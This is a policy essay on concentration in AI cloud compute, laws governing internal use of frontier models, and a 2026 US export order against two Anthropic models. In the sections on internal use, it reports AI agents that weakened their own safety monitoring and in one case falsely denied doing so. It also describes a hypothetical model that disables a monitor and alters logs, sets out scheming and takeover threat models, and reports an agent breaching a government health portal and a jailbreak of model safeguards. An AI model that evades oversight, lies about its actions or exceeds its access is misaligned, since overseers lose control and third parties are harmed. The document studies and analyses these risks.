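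In documents that FTC staff obtained, one cloud company wrote that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips, and that this encouraged hoarding. In 2023, a cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed "bursts of GPU capacity" but could not sign long contracts. The staff did not know whether the situation had improved since then, and chip production has grown enormously.

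Neither the cloud company nor the large developer has a reason to propose keeping 1,000 of the chips for start-ups. On these numbers, it would cost the cloud company about $6.6 million, and the developer would give up capacity to help its competitors. An industry-wide pledge would not help much, because a cloud company that ignored it would win the largest customers.

These deals can also harm others outside the contract. The start-ups' customers have fewer products to choose from, and the public depends on a few companies' systems. Kirkwood recounts how a Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 disrupted government services, healthcare, schools and policing. A patient whose appointment was cancelled had no contract with Microsoft and no say in which cloud the hospital used.

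### What US and UK authorities did

Merger law, the obvious tool against deals that tie large companies together, mostly covers changes of control or influence, and these investors bought minority stakes. The CMA examined all three partnerships that the FTC studied and concluded each time, most recently in March 2025, that the deal did not qualify for a merger investigation.

In January 2024 the FTC instead ordered the five companies to hand over information under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its staff report of January 2025 disclosed contract terms that outsiders could not otherwise have confirmed. The report raised concerns that the partnerships could limit other developers' access to chips and skilled staff and make it costly to switch cloud providers, and that they gave the cloud companies sensitive information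 about their partners. Each of the three cloud companies also builds its own models, so it may learn a competitor's costs, customer numbers and chip needs.

The report contained no finding that anyone had broken the law and no orders. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became the FTC's chairman days later, welcomed the factual parts but dissented from the section on possible harms, which he considered speculation. His objection had some merit, because the staff had studied only five companies and acknowledged that they had not analysed the market. But if an authority must prove a likely harm before discussing it, it will usually act after the contracts are signed. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (August 2025) still described the report's significance as uncertain.

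The CMA had stronger powers and reached firmer conclusions. In July 2025, its inquiry group found that AWS and Microsoft had significant market power and had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. Fewer than 1% of customers switched providers in a year. Customers who want to leave face egress fees (charges for moving data out of a cloud) and often have to rewrite software that depends on one provider's features. Microsoft charged AWS and Google more for some of its software than it charged some of its own cloud customers.

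UK customers spent £10.5 billion on these services in 2024. As an illustration, the CMA calculated that prices 5% above those in a well-functioning market would cost customers about £500 million a year extra (10.5 − 10.5/1.05 = 0.5). It did not find that prices were 5% too high.

The inquiry was mainly about ordinary cloud services. The group found that AI had not yet materially changed competition in these services, and that only a small number of customers, mostly AI developers, rented clusters of AI chips. It also decided that agreements that commit customers to spending a set amount, which are common across the industry, did not harm competition in their current form. The decision would have done little to help a start-up that could not rent chips.

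The group recommended that the CMA's board consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose binding rules on each company. In March 2026 the board chose not to open those investigations for now. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists what the two companies offered instead:

- no egress fees for UK customers who switch even one service, for at least 180 days
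- lower fees for customers who use several clouds at once
- direct connections between their data centres and Google's
- a clear process for requesting the technical information needed to connect clouds

The offers are non-binding, as Tech Policy Press pointed out. Some were also modest. Microsoft had already abolished egress fees worldwide for customers leaving Azure, so for many customers the UK terms mainly added the right to move single services, according to The Stack. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* suggested that the decision would raise doubts about whether the CMA was using its new powers enough. But the voluntary changes took effect sooner than a designation would have, and the CMA can still open an investigation.

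The CMA has concluded that the changes are not enough. In October 2026 it said the companies could do more, and in November it asked cloud developers for evidence on two technical obstacles to using several clouds, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). It had found no real progress on Microsoft's software prices, so it pursued those separately and proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

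### Europe's gatekeeper decision and switching rules

On 8 December 2026, the European Commission designated AWS and Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition rules for the largest digital platforms. A company normally becomes a gatekeeper once a service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. Cloud companies had stayed outside the law because they sell mainly to businesses, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission can designate a service below those thresholds after an investigation, and it had opened two such investigations in November 2025.

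The European Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services partly because of their nearly two decades of market leadership and proprietary features that make it hard to leave, according to *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. Its preliminary findings, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), had also called the companies' AI tools and partnerships a "decisive factor in cloud procurement". A year earlier, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had found only a limited effect from AI. Both may have been right, since the CMA expected AI to matter more over time.

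Amazon and Microsoft have until early June 2027 to comply, and the Commission can fine either company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for failing to do so. Amazon plans to challenge the decision in court, while Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google Cloud (Faisal, 2026, *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*). The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration and supports the designation, also wants the Commission to investigate Google. Google Cloud has a smaller market share, but its parent owns more AI compute than anyone else, so Microsoft's objection is stronger for AI than for ordinary cloud services.

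The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires a gatekeeper to let users move their data out continuously and switch between software services offered through its platform. Kirkwood notes that few of the DMA's other duties were written for cloud services. The duty to offer business users fair and non-discriminatory access, for example, covers only app stores, search engines and social networks. A French start-up could therefore take its data out of Azure more easily, but it could not use the access duty to demand chips that Microsoft had reserved for OpenAI. The DMA also does not cover Nvidia's chip sales. A third Commission investigation, into whether the DMA suits cloud services, is still open.

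The EU's Data Act covers small cloud providers as well as gatekeepers. Since September 2025 it has let customers switch with no more than two months' notice, and the provider must normally complete the move within 30 days. From 12 January 2027 providers may not charge switching fees, including egress fees. GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) observes that the Data Act and the DMA deal with different parts of a migration.

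A German company that stores 500 terabytes, and would otherwise pay 8 cents a gigabyte to move it, would save €40,000 under the new rule. If three engineers need a year to rewrite its software for the new cloud, at €100,000 each, the company would still have to pay €300,000. The Data Act requires open interfaces for many services, which should reduce that cost but will not remove it.

The Data Act's rule on switching charges has even less effect on deals between the largest AI companies, because its definition of those charges excludes early termination penalties. A developer that has committed to spend $4 billion with a cloud provider can move its data elsewhere for free but still owe the $4 billion.

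### Public compute against private clusters

Governments can also build their own computing capacity. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and the EU's EuroHPC programme give researchers access to publicly funded machines. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, treats such programmes as a possible commons, a shared resource whose users help set the rules. That would give start-ups and universities a say they lack in a private cloud.

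Europe's JUPITER supercomputer in Germany has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100 for training. OpenAI used more than 70 times as much compute at the end of 2025, and about 320 times as much as Britain's Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 similar chips. In 2023 a US task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). At the rate Epoch AI projects, the hyperscalers now spend that much in about 30 hours.

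Public supercomputers are still large enough for serious work. At 40% utilisation, JUPITER could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 12 days if it ran a single job, but many scientific projects share it. A team with 1,000 of its chips for a month could perform about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is plenty for a specialised medical or climate model but far too little to compete with OpenAI.

The EU also plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If those were Nvidia B200s, one site would have the computing power of about 228,000 H100s, or 13% of what OpenAI used in December 2025. OpenAI's compute has been quadrupling every year, so the percentage will be much lower by the time a gigafactory opens. Most public programmes also buy their chips from Nvidia, which does not reduce dependence on that company.

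### The case for scale

Supporters of the large companies argue that the companies' size makes cloud services cheaper. AWS told TVBEurope that the CMA had ignored "clear evidence of robust competition" and that cloud computing had cut costs dramatically. The CMA agreed that larger providers have lower average costs. But AWS and Microsoft have earned sustained returns above their cost of capital, which suggests that they kept much of the savings. The CMA also found that some prices had risen while others fell.

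Speed is a better argument for these deals. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A small cloud company could not borrow enough to build for a customer that size, and a public programme would probably still be choosing a site. People who use the resulting models benefit from faster construction.

Size can also help with security. A large company can afford specialists to protect model weights, and governments can supervise five owners more easily than five hundred. However, a fault or successful attack at a large provider affects far more people, as the November outage did.

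The law firm Steptoe notes that cloud computing has no single monopolist, and that Google, Oracle, IBM and Alibaba also compete. The five developers in the first table certainly release competing models at great speed. But their suppliers own parts of several of them:

| Investor | In OpenAI | In Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% in October 2025 | Up to $5 billion agreed |
| Amazon | Up to $50 billion agreed | $13 billion, and up to $20 billion more |
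| Google | – | $2.55 billion by January 2025 |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | Up to $10 billion agreed |

Amazon gains less from helping Anthropic beat OpenAI if it owns shares in both. Amazon may still compete just as hard, and minority shareholders may have little influence over a developer's prices. But shared ownership makes the number of competitors a poor guide to how independent they are.

Most arguments for scale support building large data centres but offer little support for exclusivity or egress fees. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in October 2025 and its exclusive rights six months later, and OpenAI's spending on compute kept growing. A competition authority could probably ban such terms without slowing construction much. Long reservations are harder to ban, because lenders may refuse to finance a new data centre until a customer has promised to pay for it.

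## Laws on AI used inside the company that built it

Contracts between cloud companies and AI developers set where a developer gets its chips and what it pays, but they mostly leave the developer free to decide how it uses its models internally. Internal use also involves no customers who would have to accept terms of service. Employees who use the models have contracts with the developer, but these usually require them to keep its secrets.

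Outsiders also have little chance of noticing a problem. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a released model draws users' complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage, whatever its developer discloses. A model kept inside the company draws none of these. It may also have fewer restrictions than the public version. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let a model change the company's code or start training runs.

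Internal use can last for months. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff used several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while the company was still training it.

### AI-written code and AI-led research

In 2024 Google used AI to write more than a quarter of its new code. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, treated that as an early sign of AI doing developers' own work. By September 2026 Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, according to a securities filing that Infobae described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

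These figures measure the volume of code, not its value. Anthropic's chief executive had already given a figure of about 90% in 2025, so the share cannot rise much further. The share of research that AI leads is more informative. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so the exact number should be read with some caution, but the upward trend is clear. It matters outside the company because a flaw in a model that does this work can carry over into the next model the public uses.

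An AI agent can also do damage outside the company that built it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

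### Loss of control and hidden power

Stix and colleagues focus on two threats. One is that a company automates its AI research with a model that secretly pursues its own goals, which researchers call scheming. Because the model does useful work, the company gives it more access and computing power, and may even let it replace some of the staff who check for scheming. By the time anyone notices, the company may no longer be able to control the model.

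The other threat is that AI research could speed itself up and give one company an enormous lead without the public or the government knowing. This could happen even if the company's models obey it. Stix and colleagues worry that such a company could accumulate enough power to disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or suddenly.

No one has shown that either scenario has happened, but there is some evidence for parts of the first. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence but it had no satisfying explanation. The power scenario is more speculative because it requires one company to get far ahead, and several developers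 currently release competing models.

Stix and colleagues recommend that companies:

- extend their safety policies to internal use, and test models for scheming before staff start using them
- restrict who can use the most capable models, and for what
- create a board to decide on internal deployment and a team to monitor it
- give selected staff and government agencies details of a model's capabilities and safety tests before internal use begins
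- plan with governments for emergencies

These recommendations are for companies, which can ignore them. State legislatures have since required safety policies for internal use and some reporting to government, but not an approval board or limits on which employees may use a model.

### Four laws compared

California acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has been in force since January 2026. New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the governor signed the final version in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In July, Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

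New York and Illinois copied much of California's wording. All three laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that never leaves the company needs no public transparency report. But a large developer must still publish a "frontier AI framework", a safety policy that includes how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and send the state summaries of its assessments of that risk. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or evading control.

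| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁵ FLOP for the strictest duties |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | None |
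| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Register of large developers | No | Yes | Yes | No, but developers must notify the Commission of the largest models |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes | Through a general EU directive |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

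In all three states, a developer also has 24 hours to warn a suitable authority of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European deadlines come from BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The state laws make a large developer's published safety framework enforceable by letting the state's attorney general sue if the developer breaks it. The developer can still weaken the framework, but must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. This is a modest constraint, because the new version can take effect before anyone outside the company has read it.

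California's law also has an unusual exception for cases where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. For example, a defence contract that required a developer to keep a model's internal use secret from state officials could override the reporting duty.

The EU rules are harder to compare because, as Pistillo explains, it is still unclear whether the AI Act covers internal use. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service, a phrase it defines to include the company's "own use". But it exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, as well as systems built solely for scientific research. The Act would probably apply if a developer's Paris office used an unreleased model to screen job applicants, but probably not if its San Francisco laboratory used the same model to design experiments.

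Most duties on general-purpose models apply only when a company puts the model on the EU market. The Act's preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A developer could argue that using a model to write its own software is purely internal, but a regulator could answer that this work is essential to a service for others, because the software runs a chatbot with millions of European users.

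The voluntary Code of Practice goes further. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code's safety chapter covers four duties of companies with the most advanced models: evaluating models, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping models secure. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed both this chapter and the one on copyright.

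### One unreleased model

Suppose a San Francisco company with $5 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training finishes on 1 March 2028, after the Illinois audit rules take effect. Staff in San Francisco, New York and Chicago start using the model to write code and run experiments. The company plans to sell it in the United States and Europe from October. What does the company have to report?

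1. Before March, the company must have filed statements in New York and Illinois with its names, addresses, main owners and contacts. These do not list its models. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model it intends for the EU market will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. On 1 March it has nothing to publish. It must follow its own framework, which has to cover how it reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively internally".
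3. At the end of March, if it reports quarterly, it sends summaries of any internal-use risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, an office in New York's Department of Financial Services and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. The EU's AI Office gets the company's general safety framework but no detailed report on this model.
4. At 9 a.m. on 10 May, engineers discover that the model switched off a monitoring program during ordinary work and altered the logs to hide it. They conclude that this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company must tell New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on 13 May, and California by 25 May. It may owe the EU no report, because nobody has suffered harm and no outsider has broken in.
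5. In October it publishes a transparency report before or at the release. It must also send the AI Office a detailed Model Report before it sells the model in Europe.
6. An independent auditor checks the company's compliance with the Illinois rules once a year. The company has 30 days after receiving each audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state.

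If the company cancels the release and keeps the model for itself, the October step does not happen. The public may never learn that the model exists.

The May step depends heavily on the company's own judgement. The states require a report when a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI might not have to report the agent that falsely denied weakening the company's monitoring. The denial came after the weakening, and OpenAI could reasonably conclude that the risk of a catastrophe had barely changed.

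The Medicare breach would probably not qualify either. The other triggers require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the Australian prime minister described the direct effects as minor. Even with all three laws in force, OpenAI might therefore not have had to tell any state, or Australia, about the breach.

### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper reviewed the American and European rules in January 2026, before New York amended its law and Illinois passed one. They found three gaps: the rules' scope is unclear, assessments cannot keep up with changing models, and regulators lack information. The later laws give regulators more information but do little about the other two gaps.

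Kwon and Casper object that California and New York never define "extensive" internal use. A developer could call six months of daily coding with a model a trial rather than extensive use. Illinois copied the phrase. The gap matters somewhat less because the duty to send summaries covers assessments of any internal use, extensive or not. But the duty covers only assessments the company has made, and the company's own framework largely determines when it makes one. New York's new office could define the phrase by regulation.

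The revenue threshold leaves a bigger gap. The duties to publish a framework and send summaries apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates. A start-up that keeps its best model for internal use may have almost no revenue. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million hours of H100 time, which costs $140 million at $2 an hour. A company with no customers could raise that in one large investment round. It would still have to report critical incidents, but under all three laws only large developers can be fined for failing to report.

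The second gap arises because a developer can adjust an internal model every day, whereas customers who have built software on a model want it to stay the same. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then changes daily through February, with no single change large enough to trigger a new disclosure. The EU's Code tells companies to reassess a model when its computing power, tools or abilities change materially, but each company decides what is material.

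Quarterly summaries are frequent by the standards of regulation, but they may be too infrequent to keep up with AI. METR, a group that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of task that leading models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by almost 80% between summaries. Illinois's annual audit does not solve this, because it mostly examines past activity.

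The information gap is partly circular, because a regulator can demand documents about a model only if it knows the model exists, and it may need those documents to find out. Registration helps a little. New York will publish a list of registered developers and can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. But the list covers companies, not models, and California has no such list. The summaries also leave out the underlying test results, so officials have to trust the company's description.

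Illinois comes closest to closing this gap. Auditors there can see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. They cannot have a financial interest in the developer, which cannot make their fee depend on the audit's result.

The audit checks compliance only with the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries. The duty to report incidents is in a separate section, so an auditor would examine how the company's framework deals with incidents but would not have to check whether the company told the state about every incident it was required to report.

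A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request code, training data and model weights, far more than any state can demand. But Kwon and Casper found that the act's main sanction is to block a model's release, so it would have little force against a company that does not plan to release the model.

### What companies have disclosed

The summaries of internal-use risk that companies send to California are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot tell which companies have sent them or how long they were. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymised and combined details of the critical incidents it has reviewed. New York's first report is due from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. None of the three laws requires these reports to describe the summaries.

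Companies have published more in other places, including the system cards that accompany new models. Pistillo cites several in which Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge internal use before release. Large developers' safety policies also include thresholds for automated AI research. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to fully replace an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.5 had not reached this threshold, but that models with good supporting software might not be far off.

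OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June. The record is useful and probably more than the state laws required, but it shows how slowly a company may publish when it can choose the date.

Anthropic disclosed its figures on AI-written code in a securities filing, which it made because it was selling shares. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so the company has a strong reason to be accurate. But securities law protects investors, and it does not require a company to describe every risk its models pose to others. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI could bring more internal documents into open court.

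### Confidentiality terms and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees are often the only people who could tell a regulator that a company's summary is wrong. A confidentiality agreement can discourage them from doing so, even if a court would never enforce it against a report to the authorities. Contracts can therefore obstruct public oversight of internal use.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from using a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and from punishing them for doing so. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for raising concerns anonymously.

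*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that New York's act has no whistleblower section. Illinois's law includes a ban like California's but not California's special burden of proof. Davis Wright Tremaine describes Illinois's anonymous channel as an improvement on California's law, SB 53, but SB 53 already requires an anonymous channel with the same monthly updates.

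The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer without those duties who notices a problem has to rely on general whistleblower law. It also covers only reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate.

The second limit matters for a dispute at OpenAI. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". (Balesni co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*.) OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was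 how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote that messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The public accounts do not settle who is right. If the dispute is about what the researchers told METR, SB 53 may not help them much, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. They would have a better case if they had raised the same concerns with a manager and could show that doing so contributed to their dismissal.

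OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling which secrets employees share with outsiders, because its technology is valuable and possibly dangerous. However, developers are also expected under state law to explain how they use third parties to assess risk. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes that part of the California and New York laws as a "self-described policy commitment". The company therefore chooses its evaluators and what they may see, and can discipline an employee who tells them more. Adding approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients would partly fix this if the evaluators had to keep trade secrets confidential.

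### Trade secrets, cost and unchecked reports

Developers' most serious objection concerns trade secrets. A report on a model's abilities could help a competitor, and one on its weaknesses could help an attacker. A state emergency agency may also be easier to hack than a large AI company. Kwon and Casper accept these concerns as legitimate but point out that other industries have dealt with them. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit detailed trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing drugs on people.

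Illinois takes a similar approach to auditors. The developer can require them to read documents on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. This protects secrets well, but a company that used every restriction at once could make a complicated audit very difficult. Even if the state asks for the audit report, the developer only has to provide a redacted version.

Cost is a weaker objection for the companies these laws cover. If an audit cost $2 million and the company hired ten compliance staff at $300,000 each, the total of $5 million would be 1% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and 0.1% for the $5 billion company in the example. Three sets of deadlines and recipients are a nuisance, but the texts are so similar that one framework could serve all three states. All three also let their agencies accept a suitable federal standard for incident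 reporting in place of their own. Delay may be a larger burden, if a company has to hold back a useful model while it finishes an assessment.

The opposite complaint, that nobody checks the reports, is more persuasive. A false statement about catastrophic risk is illegal in all three states unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. But somebody has to discover that it is false, and the penalty is small. For the company with $5 billion in annual revenue, a first fine of $1 million is less than two hours' revenue. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of revenue, would be $150 million.

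Kwon and Casper suggest several remedies, including records of every change to a model, regular access for inspectors, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misdescribe internal systems. They also suggest requiring a company to comply once it uses more than a set amount of computing power to run a model. That threshold would be easier to verify than whether a model is used "extensively", but computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because correcting spelling could use far more of it than breaking into a hospital's network.

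More audits alone would not be enough, because Illinois's auditors check whether a company followed its framework, not whether the framework is adequate. A company could pass by keeping very weak promises. A New York State Senate bill from May 2026, *An Act to amend the general business law*, would have the state set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028.

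## The 2026 US order withdrawing two Anthropic models

The state reporting laws can require a developer to describe a model's risks, but they don't let officials take the model out of use. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a letter barring foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone that night.

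| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary government testing of AI models |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to both models |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners only, at the government's request |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls |
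| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
| 31 July | Date on the finished testing framework, which remains secret |
| 19 November | A rule on chips removes the export category for model weights |

### The voluntary framework

The executive order came after Anthropic announced in April that its first Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Trump had planned to sign a version in May but cancelled about three hours before the ceremony. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could become licensing, with developers needing the government's permission to release a model. The final order cut the May draft's 90-day review period to 30 days.

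The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the process as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered.
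3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The public may have to wait longer.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order also states that nothing in this section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under the section. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so Anthropic could not have sued the government for violating the limit.

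### The dispute over Fable's safeguards

Fable 5 had safeguards that passed risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On 12 June, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with cloud services, warned senior White House officials about a way of getting round those safeguards (a jailbreak), according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a "cyber weapon" work. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor software flaws. It added that the government already knew about those flaws and that other public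 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

Without the test results, outsiders can't tell who was right about the danger. If Anthropic's comparison is correct, the government had a reason to restrict GPT-5.5 as well. But it reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to comparable models. The Pentagon was in a separate dispute with Anthropic at the time, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves a political motive, but published criteria would have made one easier to rule out.

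Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls based on an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means a product reaching people who should not have it, a somewhat different concern from a flaw in the safeguards. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release, Fortune (2026) reported. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

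### How export law can reach an online model

Most export controls use a list that exporters can check in advance. The Commerce Department can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which requires an export licence at once, without a public rule or a comment period. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein describes the Anthropic order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

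The letter covered both sending the models abroad and "deemed exports", which happen when somebody in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. For example, if an Anthropic employee in San Francisco gives a file of controlled weights to an Indian colleague on a work visa, US law treats this as an export to India, even if the file never leaves the building. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

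A customer in Paris who asks Fable a question gets an answer, but not the weights. Whether Anthropic has exported anything to that customer depends on what the control covers. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities:

| What the control covers | Whose access it restricts | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who handle them | Little, since weights are probably technology |
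| Dangerous outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack | Foreign users who could obtain them | The letter named the models, not particular outputs |
| Any use of the running model | All foreign users and staff | Export law has traditionally not covered online access to software |

The Commerce Department took the broadest position, and the hardest to defend. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule under which "potential access" to technology is not a release. Deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The department could answer that rivals can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, as Anthropic has complained. But the chance of reconstructing source code doesn't make object code a release, so it is hard to see why the chance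 of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

The provisions cited in the letter also fit the order poorly. One concerns military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered all foreign nationals, including those from close allies. The other, which lets the government put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, fits better but still requires an export. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, which suggests its members doubted that existing law covered remote use.

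Anthropic had to cut off Americans as well because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A developer that had already verified every user's passport could have kept serving Americans. Such checks would make a future order less disruptive, but millions of people would have to hand over identity documents to use a chatbot.

### Could an order stop internal use?

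The letter expressly covered Anthropic's foreign employees. An export control can therefore apply to a company's internal work, which customer contracts don't govern, even before a model goes on sale.

The June order restricts people by nationality, not by what they do with the model. Suppose 100 researchers use an unreleased model to design its successor, and 40 of them are foreign nationals without permanent residence. A similar order would require Anthropic to get export licences for those 40 or remove their access. The other 60 could continue in San Francisco, even if the work itself were dangerous. Such an order could slow internal use considerably, but a company with enough staff who are citizens or permanent residents could continue it.

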